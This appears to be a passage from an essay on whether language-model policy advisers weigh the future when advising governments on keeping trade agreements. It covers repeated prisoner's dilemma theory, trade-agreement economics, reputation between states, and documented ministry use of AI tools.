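# Do AI Policy Advisers Account for Reputation and Reciprocity?

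## What would it mean for an AI adviser to account for the future?

Large language models ("models" for short) are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions, reason and act through language. Foreign and trade ministries have begun to use them in daily work, and researchers have had them negotiate and make decisions for simulated states. Many state decisions involve promises to other states. Breaking a promise may benefit a state now but harm it later, so good advice has to weigh the immediate gain against the later harm.

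Suppose a trade minister asks a model whether to raise the tariff on imported steel above the ceiling set in an agreement with a neighbouring country. The higher tariff would bring in revenue from the first month, but the neighbour would probably respond with its own tariffs, perhaps within a year, and exporters outside the steel industry would bear the cost. A model that compares only this year's revenue under the two tariffs uses one-shot reasoning, which means it picks what is best in the present round and ignores the effect on later rounds. A far-sighted model also estimates how the neighbour will respond, how long the response will last and how much weight the government puts on those later years.

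An adviser that accounts for the future can still recommend breaking the agreement, because the agreement may expire in three months or the neighbour may buy so little that its retaliation would do little harm. A recommendation to keep the agreement is weak evidence of foresight, since a model could simply be repeating the maxim that states should keep their word. Advice that changes when only the facts about the future change would be better evidence.

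The later harm can come from the neighbour or from countries outside the agreement. If the neighbour retaliates, it practises direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. A third country that is negotiating its own agreement with the minister's government may also read about the steel tariff and demand stricter guarantees, because the breach has damaged the government's reputation, or what others expect of it based on its past conduct. This is indirect reciprocity, which means treating a party according to how it treated others. A model can account for one kind of reciprocity and miss the other, for example by writing a memo that estimates the neighbour's retaliation product by product but leaves out the third country.

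### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Economists and political scientists often study such choices through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. In the tariff case, cooperating means keeping the agreed tariff and defecting means raising it. The usual points are 5, 3, 1 and 0, shown here with the minister's country first:

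| | Neighbour keeps its tariff | Neighbour raises its tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister keeps the tariff** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Minister raises the tariff** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the neighbour keeps its tariff, the minister gets 5 points by raising and 3 by keeping. If the neighbour raises, the minister gets 1 by raising and 0 by keeping. Raising is better either way, and the neighbour faces the same numbers. So both raise and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping. This mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

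In a repeated game, the two sides play this single round, the stage game, over and over, and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose the neighbour leaves its tariff unchanged until the first breach and then raises it permanently. By breaching, the minister gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether breaching is worthwhile depends on how many later rounds are likely. The continuation probability is the chance that another round follows the current one. At 0.9, nine more rounds follow on average, so the minister gives up 18 points later for 2 points now. At 0.1, the expected later loss is only about 0.2 points, so the minister gains by breaching. Breaching stops being worthwhile at a threshold between these two probabilities, which can be calculated using the theory of trade agreements.

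The same arithmetic applies to patience, because a government that is sure of future rounds but cares little about them behaves like one that doubts they will happen. Economists call the weight a government puts on the next round the discount factor. The influence of expected later rounds on present choices is called the shadow of the future.

That shadow can vanish if both sides know when the game will end, which is called a known horizon. Suppose an agreement runs for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round there is no future left to protect, so both sides raise their tariffs. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and since keeping tariffs low then won't change what happens in the tenth, they raise them in the ninth too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the two sides never cooperate.

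Backward induction requires that each side expect the other to reason the same way, and that the stage game have a single equilibrium. If the stage game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, players can enforce cooperation in earlier rounds by threatening to end on the bad one. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so far-sighted players who expect the same reasoning from each other defect in every round of a ten-round game. By this standard, a model's cooperation through the last round is not evidence that it is far-sighted.

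An open-ended game is less clear-cut, because repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to raise tariffs forever, raising them remains the best reply, however patient both are. A single defection in a long game therefore does not show that a model is short-sighted. A more useful test is whether the model cooperates more readily as further rounds become more likely, as a far-sighted player should.

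### Three hypotheses about models

The hypothesis under test is that models rely on one-shot reasoning and pursue the best result of the present round. It has two rivals. Models may respond to the future much as the theory says a far-sighted player should, or they may be agreeable, cooperating whatever the incentives. The hypotheses make different predictions for the prisoner's dilemma:

| Situation | One-shot reasoning | Far-sighted reasoning | Agreeableness |
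|---|---|---|---|
| A single round that nobody else sees | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Ten rounds, with the end announced | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Open-ended, another round unlikely | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Open-ended, another round very likely, partner punishes defection | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A single round watched by future partners | Defect | Cooperate if their later trust is worth enough | Cooperate |

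No single row is enough to distinguish all three. A model that cooperates in a long open-ended game could be far-sighted or merely agreeable, and one that defects in a single round could be short-sighted or far-sighted. Experimenters therefore need to compare the same model's behavior under at least two conditions.

Agreeableness is a plausible rival explanation for cooperation. Developers train commercial models to be helpful and considerate, and the models could carry this over into games where it lowers their scores. The prisoner's dilemma is also common in textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat the lesson that cooperation is good without working through the payoffs. Different hypotheses may be true of different models, or of one model in different settings. A model might also respond to the future in the right direction but too weakly.

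An experimenter could make the same comparison with advice by asking a model the steel question twice, once with the agreement about to lapse and once with twenty years left to run, keeping every other detail fixed. A one-shot adviser would recommend the higher tariff both times, and an agreeable one would recommend restraint both times. If the retaliation is costly enough to matter over twenty years but not over a few weeks, only a far-sighted adviser would change its answer.

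### Adviser, negotiator and player

A model can face the tariff question in three roles. As an adviser, it recommends a course of action to a human, who decides. As a negotiator, it bargains for a principal, the person or government it represents. As a player, it chooses the moves itself. Most of what researchers know about models in repeated games comes from studying them as players, but the minister needs an adviser.

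Playing a game and giving advice differ first in the information the model receives. In a typical laboratory game, the instructions give a player the payoffs as numbers and its partner's moves so far, and often specify how long the game may last. The minister's question may include none of this, so the adviser has to recognise unprompted that the neighbour will react and that other countries are watching. A model could therefore play well and still give short-sighted advice. A model may also write sensibly about retaliation when asked for advice, then defect when it plays the game itself.

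The two roles also differ in their goals. An experimenter can tell a player to collect as many points as possible. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that governments seldom have a single goal like this. They may want security, legitimacy, economic gain and survival at home all at once, so an adviser has to ask which losses the minister cares about, and when. The minister also decides what to do with the advice, and can ignore it or ask a follow-up question that brings up the possible retaliation it left out.

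Negotiation adds talk, and much of it is cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. A negotiator's assurances therefore reveal little about whether its principal will keep the deal. According to Pozniak and Sania, tests of negotiators usually measure success by only one or two things, such as the price, and simulations rarely take account of whether the agreed terms last. A model could get the top score on such a test by winning a good price in a deal that the other side abandons a year later.

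Pozniak and Sania accept single exchanges and multiple-choice questions as tests of narrow, well-defined tasks, but warn that they can mislead when researchers treat them as a measure of diplomatic judgement as a whole. The same caution applies to repeated games, which can show whether a model responds to a stated probability that the game will continue, but not whether it would raise the prospect of future dealings with a minister who had not mentioned it.

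### What foreign and trade ministries use models for

Pozniak and Sania divide foreign-policy work into research, analysis, strategy, execution and monitoring. The minister's question belongs under strategy, where their example task is drawing up a list of policy options. Most of the use that governments acknowledged in 2025 and 2026 was in research, analysis and the drafting of documents. Pozniak and Sania also found very few published tests of AI in foreign policy.

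The largest documented case is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. The department launched it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which put $18.2 million into the department's AI tools, says they speed up research and drafting. Its *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that the department's staff produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023. Users report saving about two hours a week. StateChat handles sensitive but unclassified information, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). That limit should keep classified negotiating positions out of it.

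British ministries differ in what they let staff use AI for. In April 2026 a junior foreign minister told Parliament in a written answer that FCDO staff routinely use AI for administration, research and filling in standard templates, and do not use it to draft policy advice (*Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). Two months later the FCDO told Parliament that Microsoft Copilot was the only generative AI tool it had cleared. It has also commissioned a trial of AI research tools on nineteen evidence reviews, reported in K4DD's *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (2026).

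The trade ministry was less restrictive when a member of Parliament asked it the same question. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) said that its staff use AI to help with first drafts, summaries and research, and that a human must review the output. The finance ministry, HM Treasury (2026), went further and told Parliament that its officials use AI tools alongside other evidence to produce policy drafts.

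Other government bodies have published less about how they use AI. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates trade matters, lists first drafts, briefings and email sorting among its AI uses in the *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), with at most 100 users for each. Australia's foreign and trade ministry promises human oversight in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* and includes "policy and legal" among the areas where it applies AI, a label that could cover anything from checking citations to weighing options.

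Strategic advice appears mostly in plans, prototypes and one official's remarks. Kruchoski's *How Diplomats Are Actually Using AI* describes a six-hour hackathon where American diplomats built chatbots for negotiation training. A tool that draws negotiation strategies from oral histories and diplomatic records is still being tested, according to ADST, the association for diplomatic studies that supplied the oral histories. In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates' trade ministry signed a contract for an AI platform meant to support policymaking and trade negotiations, according to Aletihad's *Ministry of Foreign Trade partners with Presight* (2026). The announcement described the platform's planned functions but did not specify whether a language model would perform them.

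The closest example to the minister's question comes from Russia. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told reporters that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. He said one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the output. The state news agency ПРАЙМ reported his remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) without naming a negotiation where this had been done. The request he described is also one-shot. It concerns how much one side can get into the text, and leaves it to the model to consider whether the other side would keep honouring an agreement so favourable to Russia.

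None of these accounts describes a model recommending that a government keep or break an agreement. Some people suspect that a chatbot supplied the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025, but this has not been confirmed. The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret because governments have reasons to hide how they prepare for negotiations and vendors have reasons not to discuss failures. Pozniak and Sania therefore expect the most consequential uses to be the least visible.

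Even under a rule against AI-written policy advice, a model can shape advice through research and drafting. An official who asks a model to summarise the case for a steel tariff receives a selection of considerations. If the summary covers revenue and jobs but leaves out a third country that is still negotiating, the official may pass the omission on to the minister without noticing.

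## What does trade-agreement theory predict?

The minister's decision depends on how much the country gains by breaching the agreement and how much it loses in each later round. In trade policy, both amounts come from how tariffs affect prices. Trade economists have used these effects to work out when a government should keep an agreement that no outside authority can enforce.

### Why a large country gains from a tariff

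If the importing country is a big enough customer, foreign sellers pay part of a tariff by lowering their prices, and buyers at home pay the rest. Suppose the minister's country imports 100 units of steel a month at $100 each, then sets a tariff of $10 a unit. Buyers cut their orders to 90 units, so the foreign mills drop their price to $96. Steel now costs $106 at home, so home buyers pay $6 of every $10 collected and the foreign mills pay $4.

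The $6 only moves money from buyers to their own government, but the $4 comes from abroad and totals $360 over 90 units. The country also loses about $30 (half of 10 units times the $6 price rise) on the 10 units it no longer imports, because some buyers do without and others switch to domestic steel that costs more to make. That leaves the country $330 better off. The foreign country loses $380, so the two together are $50 worse off.

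*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) explains why a small tariff benefits a large country but a very high one may not. The country saves money on every unit it still imports and loses only on the units it stops importing, so at first the saving is much larger than the loss. As the tariff rises, fewer units are left to save on, and each additional unit lost costs more. If demand and supply keep responding at the same rate, the net gain in the steel example peaks at a tariff of about $29 and disappears at about $57. A small country gains nothing at any tariff, because its purchases are too small to affect the world price.

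The best tariff for a large country, if nobody retaliates, follows a rule that Ossa and Redding credit to Harry Johnson's work in 1953:

optimal tariff = 1 / foreign export-supply elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which foreign sellers increase their exports when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 4, buying 1% more steel pushes its price up by a quarter of 1%, and the country pays that increase on all the steel it imports. An extra unit priced at $100 therefore costs the country $125, because it adds $25 to the bill for the other units. An individual importer ignores the $25 because other importers pay nearly all of it. A 25% tariff makes each importer pay the full $125. If foreign supply is less responsive, with an elasticity of 2, the optimal tariff is 50%.

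The evidence that governments use this power is mixed. Ossa and Redding cite a 2008 study of 15 countries that were outside the World Trade Organization (WTO) and so could set tariffs as they liked. Their tariffs were about 9 percentage points higher on goods where they had medium or high market power than on goods where they had little. However, most studies of the American tariffs of 2018–2019 and 2025–2026 found that foreign exporters barely lowered their prices, which Ossa and Redding call puzzling for such a large economy. Many of these studies compare products or countries with each other, so they would miss a price fall common to all of them. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) estimates that the 2025 tariffs had a small net effect on American welfare. Whether that effect was a gain or a loss depends on how far foreign prices moved, and the paper considers the data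 inconclusive.

### Why mutual tariffs form a prisoner's dilemma

In the steel calculation, the neighbour did nothing. If the neighbour also sets its best tariff, each country pushes down the price of the other's exports and the two effects largely cancel. Both countries are left with expensive imports and inefficient domestic production.

A 2014 study by Ossa, which Ossa and Redding summarise, estimated these effects for many countries at once. A government would choose an average tariff of about 62% if it faced no retaliation and about 63% in a full trade war. Its best tariff is therefore almost the same whether or not others retaliate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Negotiated tariff cuts could raise welfare by up to 3.6% on average compared with the trade war.

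Countries of very unequal size may not face this dilemma. Bagwell and Staiger (2016) note in *The Design of Trade Agreements* that a country much larger than its partner may prefer the trade war to free trade, because it gains more from cheaper imports than it loses from the partner's tariff. If it does, fear of a trade war will not make it accept free trade, however patient it is. It might still accept a deal that leaves some of its own tariffs in place, since some other combinations of tariffs would make both countries better off than the trade war does.

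Retaliation is common enough to take seriously. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs* (den Besten et al., 2026) studies 180 years of American trade policy and finds that foreign tariffs rose significantly after American tariff increases in the postwar era, while the foreign response was more modest before the war.

### The threshold for keeping an agreement

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because the future cooperation it would lose by breaking the agreement is worth more than the immediate gain. *Strategic Aspects of Trade Policy* (Dixit, 1987) treats governments as players who each know that the others are reasoning about them, whereas trade theory had long assumed that only one government was active in setting policy. The paper shows that when governments interact repeatedly, the threat of future punishment can keep tariffs below the level they would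 choose in a single round.

The simplest such threat is grim trigger, a strategy that answers one defection with permanent defection. The neighbour in the previous section used it. To find the point at which it deters a breach, call the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, 0). Let δ be the continuation probability. If the minister keeps the agreement in every round, the expected total is

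R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If the minister breaches now, the country gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the usual payoffs this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At that probability one more round follows on average, so the 2 points a country gains by breaching now equal the 2 points it expects to lose later. S does not appear in the formula because a country that breaches against grim trigger is never the only one cooperating. The threat is credible because neither side can gain by lowering its own tariff once both have raised them.

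The threshold moves when the payoffs change:

| Case | T | R | P | Lowest continuation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Larger gain from breaching | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Milder trade war | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| More valuable agreement | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

A milder trade war makes the agreement harder to sustain, because the minister has less to fear from breaking it. A country with many other suppliers and customers may therefore be a less reliable partner than one that depends on the agreement.

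These thresholds assume that the government values future points as much as present ones. If it values next year's points at 80% of this year's, the effective weight on the next round is 0.8 times the continuation probability, so that probability must be at least 0.625 for the weight to reach 0.5. A government that expects to lose the next election might need an even higher probability.

Slow retaliation has a similar effect. In *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, Maggi (1999) interprets the length of a round as the time partners take to observe a tariff and respond. He cites an argument that this lag is often long, so economists should not assume a weight close to 1. In the tariff game, if the neighbour takes two rounds to respond instead of one, the minister collects the temptation payoff twice and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If the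 neighbour takes three rounds, the threshold is about 0.79.

Cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes above the threshold. According to a family of results called the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any feasible set of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the tariff game, each country can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always raising its tariff. Two very patient countries could therefore settle on full cooperation, or on an arrangement where the neighbour raises its tariff every third round and the minister puts up with it. The neighbour would then average about 3.7 points a round and the minister 2.

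The minister therefore cannot use the theory to predict which agreement to expect. Maggi concludes from work on repeated tariff games that an institution such as the WTO may help countries settle on one of the better equilibria.

### How long punishment must last

Permanent retaliation is a crude threat. Suppose instead that after a breach both sides raise their tariffs for a fixed number of rounds, k, and then return to the agreement. The breach still gains T − R once, and the country now loses R − P in only k later rounds. It is deterred if

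T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

With the usual payoffs both differences are 2, so the sum in brackets must be at least 1. One round of punishment can never be enough, because δ is below 1 whenever the game might end. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a continuation probability of about 0.62. Longer punishments bring the threshold closer to 0.5:

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest continuation probability |
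|---|---|
| 1 | Never enough |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

The first few rounds of punishment provide most of the deterrence. Extending punishment from two rounds to three lowers the threshold by about 0.07, while extending it from five rounds to permanent punishment lowers it by less than 0.01.

Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, answers a single breach with a single round of retaliation, yet it can deter breaches when the continuation probability δ is at least two-thirds. The result differs from the table's first row because the table assumes that both sides raise their tariffs during the punishment, which gives the breaching country 1 point. Under tit-for-tat, that country must lower its tariff while its neighbour's is still high if it wants to restore cooperation, so it gets 0. It loses 3 points in that round, and 3δ outweighs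 the gain of 2 from the breach when δ is above two-thirds.

Short punishments are useful because governments can misjudge each other. If the neighbour wrongly concludes that the minister has cheated, and the continuation probability is 0.9, each country loses an expected 18 points from permanent punishment, compared with about 3.4 from two rounds. Mistaken punishment is a realistic risk because governments can protect an industry with safety standards, licensing rules and other measures that are harder to see than a tariff.

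Costly breakdowns in cooperation can occur even when nobody has cheated or misread the evidence. In *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information*, Riezman (1991) studied countries that could not fully observe each other's protection and so retaliated when imports fell too far. The threat of retaliation kept tariffs low most of the time, but random falls in imports still set off periods of high tariffs. An observer who saw only one of those periods might wrongly conclude that the countries were ignoring the future.

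The threat of permanent punishment is also less of a deterrent if the minister expects the neighbour to realise that, after a breach, both countries would be better off forgiving it and starting again. Maggi expects that allowing for such renegotiation would limit how severely each partner can credibly punish.

### Why an agreement may allow higher tariffs

The discussion so far has assumed that the gain from breaching is the same in every round, but trade volumes change. In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (working paper 1988, article 1990), Bagwell and Staiger asked what happens to a self-enforcing agreement when imports suddenly surge. In their model, two countries trade one good, and random changes in output make the volume of trade vary from period to period. Both governments see this volume before setting their tariffs.

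A tariff takes a little from foreign sellers on each unit imported, so a country gains more from it when imports are higher. A surge in trade therefore increases the temptation to break the agreement. The value of future cooperation stays the same, because in this model a surge today doesn't help predict trade tomorrow. The countries can sustain free trade up to a certain volume. Above that volume, the lowest tariff that both will respect is positive and rises with the volume.

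The tariff game can illustrate this. At a continuation probability of 0.6, an average of 1.5 more rounds follow, so the minister loses an expected 3 points from a permanent trade war. Breaching in a normal round gains only 2 points, so the minister complies. If a surge raises the gain to 4 points, the minister breaches. But if the agreement permits a moderately higher tariff during surges, exceeding that tariff gains only 2.5 more points, so the minister uses the permitted tariff and stays within the agreement.

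Real agreements contain such provisions. Safeguard rules let a government raise tariffs temporarily when a surge of imports threatens an industry, and antidumping rules let it act against imports sold at unfairly low prices. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory on antidumping and safeguard tariffs and found American policy broadly consistent with it. Their main findings held when they also accounted for domestic politics. A government that raises a tariff may therefore still care about the future. An adviser would need to know whether the agreement permits the increase and whether the neighbour would treat it as a breach.

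### Reciprocity and the WTO's rule on retaliation

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the rules for most world trade from 1948 until the WTO succeeded it in 1995. One of its main principles is reciprocity, meaning that each government in a negotiation is expected to offer as much new market access as it receives. Another is non-discrimination, which requires a government to charge all members the same tariff on a given product.

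*An Economic Theory of GATT* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1999) connects these principles to the price effects of tariffs and treats them as simple rules that help governments reach efficient agreements. As Ossa and Redding describe this account, tariff changes are reciprocal if they change the value of a country's imports and exports by equal amounts at existing world prices. If the minister cuts the steel tariff alone, the country buys more foreign steel and pushes up its price. If the neighbour makes a matching cut, it buys more of the first country's exports and pushes up their price too. These changes offset each other, so neither country's exports become cheaper relative to its imports.

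The same logic works in reverse. If the minister raises the steel tariff and the neighbour withdraws concessions of equal value, relative world prices return to where they were, so the minister's country no longer gains at foreigners' expense. Bagwell and Staiger (2001), in *Reciprocity, non-discrimination and preferential agreements in the multilateral trading system*, describe this as neutralising the effect of a country's trade policy on world prices. A government may still want the tariff because it values domestic steel jobs.

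The WTO applies a similar standard to breaches. If a member loses a dispute and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the injured member to suspend concessions equivalent to the harm, but it cannot raise tariffs or collect fines itself. If the steel tariff costs the neighbour $200 million a year in exports, the neighbour may impose tariffs that reduce exports from the minister's country by about the same amount. The neighbour must stop when the steel tariff ends, and it generally cannot seek compensation for losses from before retaliation began.

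Equivalent retaliation does not punish a breach that ends before the retaliation starts. Suppose the case takes two rounds and the neighbour leaves its tariffs alone while it waits. The minister gets 5 points in each round and drops the steel tariff just before the neighbour can retaliate. The country has gained 4 points and goes unpunished. The rule limits how much a country can gain from a long breach, but deterring a short breach requires something else, such as the loss of goodwill in later negotiations.

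Governments do not always wait for the WTO either. The United States imposed its 2018 tariffs without the WTO's authorisation, and several trading partners both filed cases and imposed tariffs of their own, according to Ossa and Redding.

### What other countries add

If breaches are public, countries that were not harmed can respond as well. Maggi showed that this may not make an agreement any stronger, even though the minister has more to lose.

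Suppose the minister's country has separate agreements with two identical neighbours, each with the usual payoffs. If only the injured neighbour retaliates, the threshold is 0.5. If both retaliate against any breach, a minister who breaks one agreement gains 2 points and loses 4 in every later round, which lowers the threshold to one-third. But a minister who is going to lose both agreements anyway may as well break both. Breaking both gains 4 points and loses 4 in every later round, so the threshold is 0.5 again. Shared punishment therefore gives a state no more reason for restraint if it can break all its symmetric agreements at once, but does help if the state can breach only one of them, for instance because only one covers steel.

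Shared punishment also helps when partners are unequal in power. Maggi calls a country more powerful than its partner if it loses less from a trade war between them. Suppose one neighbour is strong and can cost the minister 4 points a round by retaliating, while the other is weak and can cost only 1 point. Breaching either agreement gains 2 points:

| Agreement | Gain from breach | Loss in each later round | Lowest continuation probability |
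|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neighbour alone | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Weak neighbour alone | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both, with shared punishment | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |

At a continuation probability of 0.5, the minister would keep the agreement with the strong neighbour and break the one with the weak neighbour. If the strong neighbour would also punish breaches against the weak one, the minister would keep both.

Maggi analyses three countries, each of which is the stronger partner in one relationship and the weaker partner in the other. He compares a world where third countries never learn of breaches with one where an institution reports them to everybody. In the extreme case, each country imports only from one neighbour and exports only to the other. An exporter then cannot retaliate against its customer, because it buys nothing from that customer. Two-country enforcement therefore cannot lower tariffs at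 all, but shared enforcement can.

Third countries do not need to punish as hard as the victim. Maggi found that temporary sanctions from them are enough, and are needed only when a stronger country breaches an agreement with a weaker one. Harsher sanctions add no deterrence, because a country planning to break every agreement already expects full retaliation from each victim. They are also wasteful when governments sometimes misread each other's policies. Third countries could respond by being slower to sign new agreements or by making fewer concessions in later talks.

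Publicity matters most when a breach is hard to recognise. Any government can look up a steel tariff, but an outsider may not know whether the import surge that supposedly justified it was real. An institution that investigates and publishes its findings gives third countries a reason to act. Blocking the investigation may not protect a government, since the institution can report the refusal.

Maggi offers suggestive historical evidence. In 1951 the United States put illegal quotas on dairy imports, mostly from the Netherlands, and the other GATT members threatened severe joint action. He also reviews disputes in which a strong country withdrew a policy after a weaker one complained. He acknowledges that explicit joint sanctions had never occurred in the WTO and that subtler penalties are hard to identify. In his analysis, a state that breaches an agreement loses future cooperation with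 third countries because they have adopted a strategy of punishing it. The analysis does not settle whether real states suffer such losses.

### What happens when the end is known

The previous section showed that cooperation unravels in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with an announced end. A real tariff game may avoid this because it has a second equilibrium, in which trade stops altogether. Bagwell and Staiger's 2016 review credits this finding to Dixit. If the neighbour's tariff is high enough to block all trade, the minister gains nothing by lowering the home tariff, and the same is true for the neighbour.

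Closing the border is worse for both countries than an ordinary trade war, so they can use it as a threat near the end of the game. Suppose a closed border gives each country 0 points a round, while an ordinary trade war gives each 1. In a ten-round game, the countries could agree to keep tariffs low for seven rounds, accept a trade war in the last three, and close the border if either breaches the agreement early. A minister who breaches in the seventh round gains 2 points but then loses 3 over the last three rounds, so cooperation holds through the seventh round.

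Cooperation also depends on the policy instrument. Bagwell and Staiger found in their work on managed trade that when governments set quotas instead of tariffs, the only single-round equilibrium is no trade. Each government gains by making its quota slightly tighter than its partner's, until no trade is left. The countries then have no worse outcome to threaten in the final round, so they cannot sustain cooperation if they know when the game will end.

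### Other reasons for trade agreements

Some economists doubt that governments sign agreements mainly to stop each other from manipulating world prices, because governments answer to voters, industries and donors. A minister may value 1,000 steel jobs more than a larger gain spread across millions of consumers. The 1999 framework allows for this by letting governments care about the distribution of income as well as its total. Politics changes which tariffs a government wants, but the dilemma remains because each government still has a reason to push part of the cost onto foreigners.

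Commitment is a stronger rival explanation. Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare argued in 1998 and 2007 that a government may sign an agreement to protect itself from lobbying at home, as Ossa and Redding recount. If steel firms expect the government to give in to pressure, they may spend more on capacity or lobbying. Signing an agreement makes the government's refusal more credible. This could explain why a small country that cannot influence world prices signs one. It also gives the minister a reason to comply that doesn't depend on how the neighbour will respond. The 2016 review by Bagwell and Staiger leaves such cases out of its main framework, which assumes that a government's preferences stay the same over time.

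The price explanation has some direct support. A 2011 study by Bagwell and Staiger, which Ossa and Redding also summarise, found that countries joining the WTO agreed to larger tariff cuts on goods they had imported in large volumes, especially where they were big buyers on the world market. The price theory predicts this because high tariffs on those goods do the most harm to foreigners. The result does not rule out commitment as an additional motive.

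A powerful country may also have reasons to leave a system of rules it once supported. Aaditya Mattoo and Staiger argued in 2020 that a dominant country accepts rules partly to persuade weaker countries to trade with it. As its dominance declines, it may do better by bargaining with each partner separately.

### Five predictions for a far-sighted state

The theory supports five predictions about how a far-sighted state behaves, provided that it expects its partners to reason in the same way:

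1. **Compliance rises with the continuation probability.** With the usual payoffs and grim trigger, a state should breach when the probability is below 0.5 and can sustain cooperation above it. Where it can choose any tariff, the tariff it is willing to respect should fall gradually as the future becomes more important.

2. **Compliance falls with temptation.** Raising the payoff for breaching from 5 to 6 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. A state should also be more likely to breach if retaliation would be mild or slow, unless the agreement adjusts by permitting higher tariffs when temptation is greatest.

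3. **Compliance unravels under a known horizon.** In the prisoner's dilemma, a far-sighted state defects in every round if both sides know which round is last. It may cooperate for longer if the players have a worse equilibrium with which to threaten each other, such as a complete halt to trade.

4. **Limited punishment backs compliance.** After a breach, a state should retaliate for long enough to cancel the gain and then return to cooperation. With the usual payoffs, this takes at least two rounds in which both sides raise their tariffs, and a continuation probability of about 0.62.

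5. **Compliance rises when breaches are public.** The effect should be strongest when a powerful state deals with weak partners, or when it can break only one agreement at a time. It should vanish if all partners are equally powerful and the state can break every agreement at once.

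## How much does reputation matter between states?

The prediction that a state loses more from a breach when it is public depends on third countries responding to a breach that did not harm them. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether real states do this. If states don't, an adviser that leaves reputation out of a memo on the steel tariff has made no mistake.

### Reputation as a belief about type

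In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about its type, meaning the goals or habits that determine how it acts. The neighbour can only infer from the minister's conduct whether the minister is a calculating type, who breaks agreements whenever that is to their advantage, or a type who keeps any agreement the partner keeps.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, used this idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while even when both players know which round is last. Theory predicts defection in every round of such a game. The paper shows that cooperation can arise if one player thinks there is a slight chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat.

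Suppose the neighbour enters the ten-round tariff game believing there is a 10% chance that the minister plays tit-for-tat, and expects a calculating minister to breach immediately. It then expects 10.4 points from raising its tariff in every round and 11.1 from keeping its tariff low until the minister breaches. Keeping the tariff low risks losing one point in the first round for a 10% chance of a long period of cooperation.

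If a calculating minister breaches the agreement in the first round, the neighbour learns that the minister is calculating, and both sides raise their tariffs for the other nine rounds. The minister gets 14 points in total. By imitating tit-for-tat instead, the minister can earn 3 points a round for as long as the neighbour cooperates. A minister who would breach in a one-round game therefore has a reason to keep the agreement for most of a longer one.

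A calculating minister stops imitating tit-for-tat near the end of the game, when too few rounds remain to make the reputation worth protecting. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game. With the usual payoffs and a 10% doubt, their formula implies that the minister is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain, which covers the first 938 rounds of a 1,000-round game. The proof does not guarantee this imitation in a ten-round game at the same level of doubt, but its limits are loose and cooperation may last longer than they imply.

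Cooperation can survive even if the neighbour knows that the minister is calculating, provided the minister is unsure whether the neighbour knows. The minister still pretends not to be calculating, and the neighbour plays along, because both benefit. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

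This result qualifies the earlier prediction that far-sighted players defect in all ten rounds. A model that cooperates early and defects near the end could be protecting its reputation, but that wouldn't explain cooperation in the final round.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

States can respond to a breach by matching it or by becoming less accommodating in general. The political scientist Robert Keohane (International Organization, 1986) used the term "specific reciprocity" for the exchange of equivalent things between particular partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the exchange is less exact, and a state may view its partners as a group. Norms of obligation then matter more, because a state that helps one member of the group may have to wait for another to return the favour.

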